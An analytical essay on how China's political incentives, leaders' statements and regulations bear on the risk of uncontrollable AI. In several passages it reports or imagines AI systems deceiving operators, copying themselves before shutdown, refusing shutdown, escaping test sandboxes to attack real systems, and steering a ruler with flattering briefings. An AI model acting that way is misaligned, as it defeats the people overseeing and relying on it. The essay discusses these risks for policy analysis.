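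Something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the spending. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder and rain affect whether a crowd gathers, but they are unlikely to affect a police software budget in any other way. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This estimate depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 random divisions was 0.24, much closer to the original result.

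The researchers tested whether the software worked by looking at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Such weather had less effect where the police already owned more facial-recognition AI. An extra standard deviation of this AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks. This is what one would expect if the software helps the police. However, the evidence for the reduction of a quarter is not overwhelming, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in two of the four versions of the test.

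The companies gained as well. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 (49 per cent) more software products than it otherwise would have. About five of these were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to government purchases of AI that strengthen both the police and the industry. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. They had to infer the political motive for a contract from its timing, since no contract states one.

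The study shows that parts of the Chinese state and industry have a stake in more AI, though it is not evidence about uncontrollable AI, because a facial-recognition system can only match faces to names. The technology helped the police forces in the study, and selling it to them helped the companies grow. If a more capable and less predictable system promised similar benefits, both would have reasons to argue for it, and an official who urged caution would have to explain why the police should do without it.

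Yang's work suggests a limit to this cycle, because repression spoils some of the data it depends on. The limit is tighter for censorship than for facial recognition, because people can change what they write more easily than they can change their faces.

A more basic objection is that a government that uses AI to rule needs the AI to obey. Police have no use for software that ignores their instructions, so demand for tools of control might fund research into keeping AI under control. This demand would help most with disobedience that customers notice. The police might not notice a problem with a system that did everything they asked while also copying itself to other machines.

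### Machines in place of soldiers

Every ruler depends on people who might disobey him. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general who can protect the leader can also remove him. Xi has acted on this risk by taking the security apparatus away from his rivals. Machines have no relatives in the crowd and no political ambitions. A ruler who distrusts his officers might therefore give machines work that a more secure leader would leave to people, accepting a greater risk of malfunction to reduce the risk of betrayal.

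The evidence that this is happening in China is thin. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. But employers in many countries cut staff when they buy software, whether or not they distrust their employees.

China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to follow the advice of an AI system or explain in writing why they did not, according to a polemical essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The system also searches cases for wrong decisions and signs of corruption. Here the motive does seem to be distrust, since the software helps the centre watch judges it cannot supervise in person. However, judges can still overrule the system, so it gives machines much less control than an army of robots would.

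The same essay describes some reluctance to delegate to AI in the armed forces, where doing so would be most dangerous. It reports that people in Chinese military circles worry that AI in nuclear decision-making could start a confrontation faster than humans could stop it, and that experts expect the military, for now, to use AI to process information and guide drones and other weapons but leave complex decisions to people.

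In 2018 Harari thought AI might favour dictators, but he later argued against trusting it to protect them. In *Nexus*, his 2024 book on the history of information networks, he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*). Courtiers have sometimes ruled through an isolated monarch by controlling what he heard. An AI that supplied a dictator's information could do the same, and would need to manipulate only one person. Democracies spread information and decisions more widely, which makes it harder for an AI to gain control of everything, according to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*.

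The dictator's usual methods would not help him much either, because the threat of prison does not work on software. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future?* takes a related point from the book, that a surveillance system powerful enough to make a state completely totalitarian could sometimes act against the autocrat who built it.

Harari's argument does not require an AI that wants power. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he describes how Facebook set its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site for longer. The algorithms found by trial and error that the easiest way to do this was to spread hatred and outrage, and this contributed to violence in Myanmar. An AI system that wrote a leader's daily briefing, and learned from which briefings he liked, could learn in the same way to favour good news, and he would lose touch with events without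 anyone intending it.

The Myanmar case also weakens Harari's contrast between dictatorships and democracies. Facebook's algorithms did their damage by influencing very large numbers of people, without capturing a ruler. Democracies, with their elections and open media, are exposed to that kind of influence. China also has more than one center of power. The CAC, the economic planners, the security services and the army have their own rivalries and sources of information, and a system that misled Xi would not automatically control the rest. But the more power Xi gathers, the better Harari's description fits.

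It is also unclear what Harari's argument implies about the Party's behaviour. A leader convinced by it would keep AI well away from his own decisions and his army, which is the caution that Musk and Tegmark hoped for. But the argument concerns how vulnerable a dictator is, and he may not know he is vulnerable, because he is unlikely to suspect an adviser that always tells him what he wants to hear.

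### Fear of falling behind

Chinese leaders also have to consider that holding back on AI could threaten the regime as well as the economy. If China fell far behind the United States, it might face a stronger American military and depend on American technology. At home, people might begin to doubt a party that has promised them national revival.

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. The Hudson Institute's essay says that the authorities banned live coverage because they did not want the country to watch its champion lose. Less than two months later the central government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the centre of global AI innovation by 2030. According to the essay, the leadership saw the future as "something to seize" rather than something to fear.

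Ke's defeat can hardly have been the only cause of the national plan, because such a plan takes longer than two months to write. AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, may have mattered more. More than 280 million Chinese viewers watched that match in March 2016. The shock of ChatGPT is probably better evidence, because concern about a rival then led the Party to loosen its control by easing pressure on technology companies.

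American politicians also cite the race with China as a reason to hurry, but Party leaders may think they have more to lose. An American president whose country fell behind might lose an election or a war, but he would not expect China to end the American system of government. Party leaders have long suspected the United States of wanting to end their rule, and they would see a decisive American lead in AI as a way to do it.

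Even so, fear of falling behind pushes a government towards some kinds of AI more than others. Beijing could compete hard in factory robots, drones and chips while being slow to build agents that act on their own for weeks. Rivalry leads to uncontrollable AI only if leaders think the systems that are hardest to control will also determine who wins. They might reach that view by watching what American laboratories build, which gives Washington some influence over how much risk Beijing takes. If American laboratories verifiably slowed down, Chinese leaders would have less reason to fear holding back.

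### A worked example

The effect of these pressures depends on how much leaders value power, and a few invented numbers make this easier to see. The model is an original illustration and comes from none of the works discussed above. It extends the earlier inequality about AGI to any decision to press ahead with risky AI. *V* and *p* are still the value of staying in power and the chance of losing it by pressing ahead, *q* replaces *r* as the chance of losing it by holding back, and *B*, the other net benefits of pressing ahead, can now be negative. The ruler presses ahead if

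(*q* − *p*)*V* + *B* > 0.

| What the ruler believes | *p* | *q* | *B* | Result if *V* = 50 | Result if *V* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing ahead is more dangerous | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | +1, presses ahead | −3, holds back |
| Holding back is more dangerous | 0.02 | 0.10 | −5 | −1, holds back | +3, presses ahead |

In the first row, the ruler thinks risky AI could bring him down but would also make the country richer. He takes the risk when he values power at 50, but not when he values it at 100. This is the ruler Tegmark has in mind. In the second row, the ruler thinks a rival will bring him down if he holds back, but pressing ahead is expensive and he would rather spend the money on something else. Here, valuing power at 100 instead of 50 makes him press ahead. In both rows, his decision changes when *V* passes 62.5.

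A higher priority on power thus strengthens the effect of leaders' beliefs about *p* and *q*. Someone who knows only that the Party cares a great deal about power cannot tell which row its leaders are in. Rivalry raises *q*, and so does the belief that AI is essential to ruling.

Blindness does harm by making the ruler misjudge *p*. Suppose *V* is 100, *q* is 0.05 and *B* is zero. If subordinates have told the ruler that *p* is 0.02, he gets a result of +3 and presses ahead. If *p* is really 0.10, the result should have been −5. Bad information has led him to endanger his power, which he values most, and the more he values it, the more the error harms him.

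The model treats the value of power and the quality of information as separate, but they may be linked. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, offers a theory of how. Repression makes a dictator safer today but raises the stakes for him later. He then cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes a wrong decision more likely. On this theory, a rational ruler can end up in an information bubble even in a regime with strong institutions. Applied to AI, the theory predicts the worst combination, in which *V* and the error in *p* rise together.

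The theory may fit AI less well than it fits war, because a leader planning an invasion relies on generals and spies who owe him their careers, while the Politburo has invited outside experts to lecture it on AI. Those experts may still not feel free to say alarming things in front of Xi.

The model also uses one number, *V*, for every way of losing power, so in it being overthrown is as bad for the ruler as human extinction. For some rulers this may be nearly true. Political scientists use the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for leaders who keep fighting a war at terrible odds because they expect prison or death if they lose, and a bigger defeat could hardly make things worse for them. A ruler in that position has little selfish reason to consider human extinction much worse than his own fall.

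Suppose two leaders each score staying in power as 100 and human extinction as 0. The first expects to be killed if he loses power, and scores that outcome as 5. The second expects a comfortable retirement and scores it as 80. Both believe that pressing ahead with AI carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and will otherwise keep them in power, and that holding back carries a 12 per cent chance of losing power and no chance of extinction. Pressing ahead is worth 90 to each of them, while holding back is worth 88.6 to the first and 97.6 to the second. The first leader would therefore accept the risk of extinction and the second would hold back, even though they agree on the probabilities.

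Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, retired, while Zhou Yongkang, who once ran the domestic security services, is serving a life sentence. A Chinese leader's willingness to gamble on uncontrollable AI might depend on which of these outcomes he expects for himself, and a long campaign of purges gives him more enemies to worry about. It would also depend on whether he cares about anything that would outlast him. A ruler who wanted his grandchildren to live, or China to survive, would consider extinction far worse than his own death, and could then be as cautious as a leader who expected a comfortable retirement.

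## What Party leaders say about losing control of AI

The ruler in the worked example acts on what he believes about the chance of losing power to AI. Outsiders cannot know what Xi believes, but he and his colleagues have spoken and written about AI risk many times since 2023. They have addressed different audiences and named different dangers, sometimes including an AI that people cannot stop.

### From ethical norms to a Party resolution

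In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, a committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, considers this the first hint that worries about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had entered policy documents. He adds that the norms came from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Senior leaders had long used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks the context shows that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

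In October 2023, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative to foreign governments at a forum in Beijing. This short statement of principles includes a call to keep AI under human control at all times. In it, China also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. The drafters gave these examples of misuse but did not explain how people might lose control of AI. An official could have approved the principle of human control while thinking of a remote possibility of losing control, or of ordinary rules about human supervision.

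A few weeks later, China sent a vice-minister to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan treats this as significant but not conclusive. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had another reason to attend because they worry about being shut out of international rule-making.

In July 2024 the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior Party members, adopted a major resolution on economic and social policy, addressed to the Party's own officials. In the Party's official English translation, it includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for problems ranging from hacked servers to forbidden political speech.

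Sheehan inferred the clause's purpose from its placement. It is in a section on national security, in a subsection on public safety that also covers disaster prevention and relief, after items on food and drug safety, biological hazards and cybersecurity. A separate section covers content made by generative AI. Sheehan is therefore confident that the clause is not about content, and he thinks the Party was treating AI as a possible source of large-scale harm to the public, like an industrial disaster or an epidemic.

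This is good evidence that "AI safety" was not just another name for censorship, but weaker evidence that the Party feared AI would escape human control. Officials would treat the loss of a city's water supply as a threat to public safety whether a hacker caused it using an AI model or an AI controller caused it by ignoring its instructions. The Party's own commentaries did not make clear which kind of threat the Party meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", but none of the extreme risks that Western AI safety researchers discuss. An article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to those risks by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable.

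Party leaders' mixed signals are consistent with a divided elite. The Economist reported in August 2024 that influential people in China were split over AI, with some worried about catastrophe and others about falling behind. Sheehan notes that policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which lets officials present rapid development as cautious.

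In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was about which decisions leaders will hand over to AI, so it is little evidence of whether they fear an AI that takes control on its own.

### Xi and Li Qiang in 2025 and 2026

According to Xinhua's summary, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi devoted most of his speech at the Politburo's April 2025 study session to catching up in AI. He admitted that China had gaps in basic theory and core technologies, and discussed risk only near the end. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" but named none of them. Emergency response is the remedy on his list that most suggests concern about losing control of AI, because governments plan it for sudden accidents. But officials might want the same plans for a flood of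 forged videos or the collapse of a payment system.

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang spoke more plainly. He told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. He also mentioned job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses. The OECD labels its summary as machine-generated, so the wording may not be exact. Li may have meant that AI could escape its makers' control, or only that governments could fail to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

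Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It was his first in-person appearance at the event, which began in 2018, as Ma (2026) reports in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*. He started with innovation and growth, then turned to risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, according to the official English text of his *Keynote speech* (2026), he called for systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". The Chinese text, published by Xinhua (2026), uses the word *shikong* for "loss of control".

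Xi listed misuse and human control as separate concerns, so he did not treat them as the same thing. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". These remarks are the strongest evidence in his public speeches that he worries about AI escaping human control, but the evidence is still weak. He did not describe how people might lose control, and *shikong* ("loss of control") can also cover extremists obtaining dangerous knowledge from a model.

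He also had diplomatic reasons to raise the subject. He was hosting foreign governments, offering 5,000 training places to developing countries and celebrating a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A government that wants to lead in writing global rules benefits from raising a danger that every country shares. In the same speech he encouraged open source, but he did not mention that releasing models nobody can take back might conflict with keeping AI permanently under human control.

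The speech changed the emphasis of state media. Three days earlier, Xinhua had published *General Secretary Xi Jinping Guides AI Development and Governance* (Zhang, Sun and Gong, 2026), a survey of Xi's remarks on AI since 2018. On risks, it quoted a 2018 letter in which he mentioned law, security, jobs, ethics and government. It cited the 2023 Initiative but left out its line on human control. Two days after the speech, a Xinhua commentary, *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026), used human control as a heading and warned against AI going out of control and harming human welfare. Its examples of hidden dangers, however, were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of personal data.

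That August, Xue Lan and Chen Ying gave a much fuller account in a People's Daily essay, *Leading Global AI Governance with International Public Goods* (2026). They quoted Xi's line on human control and warned of serious consequences if a system's goals depart from human intent and people cannot intervene in time. This meaning of loss of control is narrower than the Tsinghua definition, which joins its conditions with "or". They also cited experiments in which AI systems deceived their operators, avoided intervention and protected themselves. They noted that such behaviour had mainly appeared in simulations but said nobody should ignore it.

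Xue already held these views. He chairs the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms, and in 2023 he co-authored a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. By publishing the essay, the Party's main newspaper let a scholar use his own fear of AI escaping human control to explain Xi's words, but this doesn't show that Xi had the same danger in mind. Xue and Chen Ying also praised the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models.

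On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet returned to an older formula on AI in guidelines on "new productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports that the guidelines again call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". This wording closely follows that of the Politburo session of April 2025, before Xi's remarks in Shanghai. Officials who cause major losses through blind investment will be held to account, but Reuters mentions no similar penalty for those who let a dangerous AI system loose.

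### Chen Yixin's six risks

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote one of the most detailed official accounts of the dangers of AI, which the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*, published on 13 September 2026. In the opening, reproduced in Caixin's *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026), Chen quotes Xi's instruction from the April 2025 Politburo session that China must keep the initiative in developing and governing AI. He then discusses eight aspects of Xi's thinking on the subject, starting with AI's strategic importance (translated in Cowhig, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

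Chen then sets out six risks, in an order that the financial news site JRJ's *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026) preserves:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up hostility.
2. **Cyberattack.** AI makes it easier to find and exploit software flaws. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
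3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect Chinese data, while careless Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign products.
4. **Technology controls.** Countries with a lead in AI use export restrictions, technical standards and closed products to hold others back.
5. **Governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen social bias, and the law lags behind the technology.
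6. **Warfare.** Chen argues from the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran that AI is moving from a supporting role to a central one.

None of the six is an AI that pursues its own goals or resists the people running it. Chen comes close in three places. He says that cyberattack and defence are entering a fully automated stage in which AI fights AI, but he describes this as an ability of states and organisations. He warns that outsiders could remotely take over devices through "Lobster", the nickname of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became hugely popular in China in early 2026, but the user would then lose control to another person. He also says that automated decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible, which is a problem of assigning blame after something goes wrong.

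The six risks are only part of Chen's article, and he may repeat Xi's line about human control where he describes Xi's thinking. But the list is Chen's account of what threatens China, so an omission from it is more significant than one elsewhere in the article.

According to United Daily News' *Mainland State Security Minister Warns of Six AI Threats*, Chen says China must first uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English summary, leaves this out and starts with coordination between departments. Chen also wants a platform to monitor AI risks, and Lianhe Zaobao's *Chen Yixin Names Six Major AI Risks* reports that he would use regular guidance to help companies and government bodies close security gaps. The monitoring platform might help catch an agent spreading without permission.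 Party control of the internet and data would do more against rumours and leaks.

The article came out eleven days before a planned meeting between Xi and President Donald Trump. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing was treating AI safety as a contest with adversaries, not a task shared by humanity. According to World Journal's *China's State Security Minister Warns*, he read the article as a message to Chinese companies and foreign rivals that China would not give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. This is a plausible reading of the timing. If it is right, the article is a less useful guide to what Chen privately fears most, because a minister preparing for negotiations has reason to stress what the other side is doing wrong. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten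 political stability* (2026) found no sign that Chen had timed the article to answer American executives' calls for a slower pace, which he did not mention.

### Another security official names the danger

Twelve days before Chen's article appeared, a more junior official warned about loss of control. Wang Lihong, the CAC official who had earlier urged less reliance on imported chips, is deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau. At a press conference on 1 September she named five AI risks, which Jiemian's *AI Currently Faces Five Security Risks and Challenges* (2026) lists in full. The first was technical weaknesses that make AI's output unreliable. The second was an "extreme" risk of loss of control, which she said was emerging. As evidence she cited recent safety tests in which agents escaped their isolated test environments and attacked real systems. The other three were the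 dangers of powerful agents, deliberate misuse, and technological domination by certain countries.

Wang and Chen both discussed models that are good at finding software flaws, and both used OpenClaw as an example. Wang considered what agents had done against instructions as well as what attackers could do with them, while Chen's six risks covered only the attackers.

The table sets the main texts against the two fears.

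| Text | Main audience | People misusing AI | AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign governments | Manipulating opinion, disinformation, interference | Human control as a principle |
| Central Committee resolution, July 2024 | Party officials | Not specified in the clause on AI safety | Possible, because the clause sits among public disasters |
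| Xi at the Politburo, April 2025 | Party leaders and officials | Not named | Not named, only "controllable" |
| Li Qiang in Dalian, June 2026 | International business and political leaders | Security threats | "Losing control" |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Foreign governments and the AI industry | "Abuses and malicious use" | Human control and "loss of control" |
| Wang Lihong, September 2026 | Chinese press | Cyberattack, illegal content, dangerous research | Loss of control, with examples |
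| Chen Yixin's six risks, September 2026 | Chinese officials and public | Propaganda, cyberattack, espionage, warfare | Not named |
| Party and cabinet guidelines, October 2026 | Chinese officials | Not named in Reuters' account | "Controllable" |

Party leaders speak most openly about keeping AI under human control when addressing foreigners. Documents instructing Chinese officials usually use the word "controllable", a requirement that officials can meet by filtering chatbots or buying Chinese chips. This may be because human control is mainly a diplomatic theme, or because leaders see runaway AI as a problem for international agreements, since a dangerous system built abroad could harm China too. However, Wang's press conference and the People's Daily essay, both for Chinese audiences, show that the subject also comes up at home.

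### What Chen's silence shows

One could read Chen's list as a sign of what really worries Beijing. On this view, leaders talk about humanity's shared fate at international conferences, but the head of the security service writes about enemies when he describes threats to the state. His first remedy for the dangers of AI is more Party control, which supports this reading.

A simpler explanation is that his job is to deal with enemies. The Ministry of State Security catches spies and protects the Party's rule, and its July 2025 warning about AI was also about hostile foreigners. American intelligence agencies likewise devote most of their annual threat assessment to foreign states and criminal groups. His focus on enemies therefore does not show that the government is unworried about losing control of AI.

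But Chen also covered subjects outside his ministry's usual work, including biased algorithms, export controls and laws that lag behind technology. His passage on governance discussed opaque systems and automated decisions, and he could naturally have added there that such systems might act against their makers' wishes. Censorship cannot explain the omission, since Wang had raised the subject at a press conference and her agency ran the magazine that published his article. His ministry's role explains why he put hostile propaganda and hacking near the top of his list, but it does not fully explain why he left out loss of control.

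How much the omission should count depends on how likely Chen was to leave out AI's escape if China's leaders seriously feared it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer puts the chance that they fear it at 50 per cent, and thinks a state security minister would leave it out of such a list 70 per cent of the time if they feared it and 95 per cent of the time if they didn't. The omission should then lower the observer's estimate to about 42 per cent. If the breadth of Chen's list suggests that he would have left it out only 40 per cent of the time had they feared it, the estimate should fall to about 30 per cent.

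Even the larger drop leaves considerable doubt. Chen's list is also better evidence about the ministry than about Xi. It is reasonable evidence that state security officials do not regard an AI acting on its own as one of their main threats in 2026. But Xi had talked about loss of control two months earlier, and a minister's choice of subjects does not override his remarks.

### Public words and private beliefs

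A speech records what a leader was willing to say to a particular audience. Xi might fear that AI will escape human control but say little about it because he wants companies to invest and does not want to look weak to rivals. He might also talk about human control without much fear of losing it, because doing so is easy and appeals to foreign governments.

The number of officials who repeat a phrase is also weak evidence of worry. Once Xi had spoken in Shanghai, state journalists and scholars had a reason to write about human control whether or not they worried about it, so ten articles that quote his speech are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Officials' own examples are more informative because they don't have to give them. Wang's account of agents attacking real systems is therefore better evidence of worry than a minister's promise to keep AI controllable, although it is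 evidence about Wang and perhaps her agency, not the Politburo.

Sincere statements can also leave out how likely a leader thinks the danger is, which matters most in deciding whether to press ahead. Xi could call for AI to stay under human control while believing that Chinese engineers will manage it without much trouble, and a leader who thought control might be impossible could say the same thing. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", but he did not say which he would give up if China could not have both.

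## What Chinese AI rules control, and how they are enforced

Chinese AI companies' duties come from rules that the CAC and other ministries have issued since 2021, not from Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI under human control. Most of these duties concern what AI systems tell the public, which had already caused trouble in China several years before ChatGPT.

### Two chatbots in 2017

In the summer of 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots from QQ, its messaging service, which then had more than 800 million users. One was Microsoft's XiaoBing, whose remark about the "China dream" Addison later cited in his column. The other was BabyQ, built by Turing Robot. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, reported that BabyQ got into trouble for answering no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. In another exchange, it asked whether "such a corrupt and useless political (system)" could live long, according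 to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*.

In the South China Morning Post article *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, Liu blamed China's censors for the removals. Tencent confirmed that it had taken the bots offline but did not mention their answers, so outsiders can't tell whether an official ordered the removals or the company acted first. Reuters then asked BabyQ, on its developer's website, whether it liked the Party, and the bot replied, "How about we change the topic."

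Companies outside China have also withdrawn embarrassing chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in less than a day because it repeated the racist and sexist comments that users sent it. The difference in China was which remarks led to a withdrawal.

Six years later the CAC wrote the same response into its rules. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

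### What a company must do to launch a chatbot

That duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures are binding on anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, sound or video.

Providers must get their training data from lawful sources and respect copyright and personal privacy. Their services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and produce nothing that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The same article forbids discrimination and invasions of privacy, as regulators in many countries would. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. After launch,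 the provider must handle complaints and cooperate with inspectors, who can ask about its training data and how its algorithms work. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

The wording about public opinion determines which services face the closest scrutiny. It also appears in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on deep synthesis, according to the law firm Han Kun's *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026). Under all three sets of rules, a service needs an assessment if it could influence or organise many people. A chatbot for teenagers easily meets that test, but a much more capable system sold to a few engineering firms might not, however dangerous it would be if it stopped obeying them.

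The security assessment follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the standards committee under the CAC. It lists 31 safety risks, 17 of which concern political content and discrimination. The company must reject any training data source if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must also compile a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.

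Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, about subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A chatbot that changed the topic whenever China came up, as BabyQ learned to do, would fail the second test.

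Formally, the document is technical guidance, and the national standard that took over its role in November 2025 is only a recommendation. But a company has to submit its assessment report when it files, so in practice it can't launch a chatbot for the Chinese public without following them.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands* (2026). The totals count services and applications, not models or companies, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China Raises to 1,245 the Generative AI Services Registered* (2026) makes clear. The CAC announces which services have passed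 but not how many have failed, so the totals show how large the system is but not how strict.

Three services in the latest batch, from Honor, Xiaomi and the start-up StepFun, run directly on phones, according to etnet's *CAC Files Three More Phone-Based Generative AI Services* (2026). The names of Honor's YOYO Claw and Xiaomi's miclaw echo OpenClaw, the agent that worried Chen Yixin and Wang Lihong. If these assistants act for the phone's owner as OpenClaw does, companies are now filing agents through a procedure that the CAC designed for chatbots.

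### Labels, companions and campaigns

Other binding rules deal with deception. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, found that many AI-generated videos on short-video platforms still had no label. Its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) attributes this to inaccurate detection and high computing costs, and notes that compressing or editing a file easily removes the hidden label. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that the cyberspace authorities cracked down on false information without AI labels in February 2026.

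The newest rules cover AI that imitates people, such as a chatbot that plays a friend or lover. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *Cyberspace Industry Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a state engineering research centre. CAICT called an earlier draft the first systematic rules for AI companionship. The draft would have required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene.

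The companion rules address the danger that a lonely user can become attached to a chatbot that works exactly as its maker intended. This danger involves neither misuse by the Party's enemies nor escape from human control. Any government might want to protect that user, but the Party also has a political reason to care about software that millions of people confide in. The latest filing batch, for September and October, contained one companion service.

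Officials also enforce the rules through campaigns that concentrate on one kind of abuse for a few months. In 2025 the CAC ran one against the misuse of AI, and in June it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The targets included tools for cloning voices and swapping faces, products that had skipped filing, and content without labels. CAICT describes China's system as a chain of algorithm filing, safety assessment and special campaigns. This enforcement reaches a very large number of products, but it targets deception, fraud and forbidden content.

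### Documents that address loss of control

Loss of control appears mainly in documents that companies may ignore without penalty.

| Document | Status | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding on public services | Nothing |
| Basic Safety Requirements, 2024 | Guidance that companies must follow to file | One passage, with no test |
| National emergency plan, revised 2025 | Directs government bodies | AI security among the hazards to watch |
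| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Advice | Detailed, including shutdown refusal |
| CAICT's report, January 2026 | Advice to industry | Detailed, with experiments and methods |
| Guidance on AI emergencies | In drafting since July 2026, and will be advice | Not yet known |
| National AI law | Not enacted | None in force |

The Basic Safety Requirements ask providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and also mention malware and biological or chemical weapons. TC260 placed this passage in chapter four, among the general provisions, but the assessment that companies submit covers only chapters five to eight. A company could therefore pass its assessment without having considered whether its model might copy itself. Still, the passage is good evidence that by early 2024 the committee knew about these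 risks and thought them worth mentioning to every company that wanted to launch a chatbot.

TC260 gave the subject much more space in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It published version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0, which contains the passage on AI that competes with humanity for control, in 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). The next day a foreign ministry spokesman cited the new version while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

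Version 3.0 discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. It sorts risks into five levels and includes an appendix on agents. Under the appendix, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an operator retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. Together, these measures would greatly reduce the risk from the agent imagined earlier, which copies itself to another machine before its shutdown.

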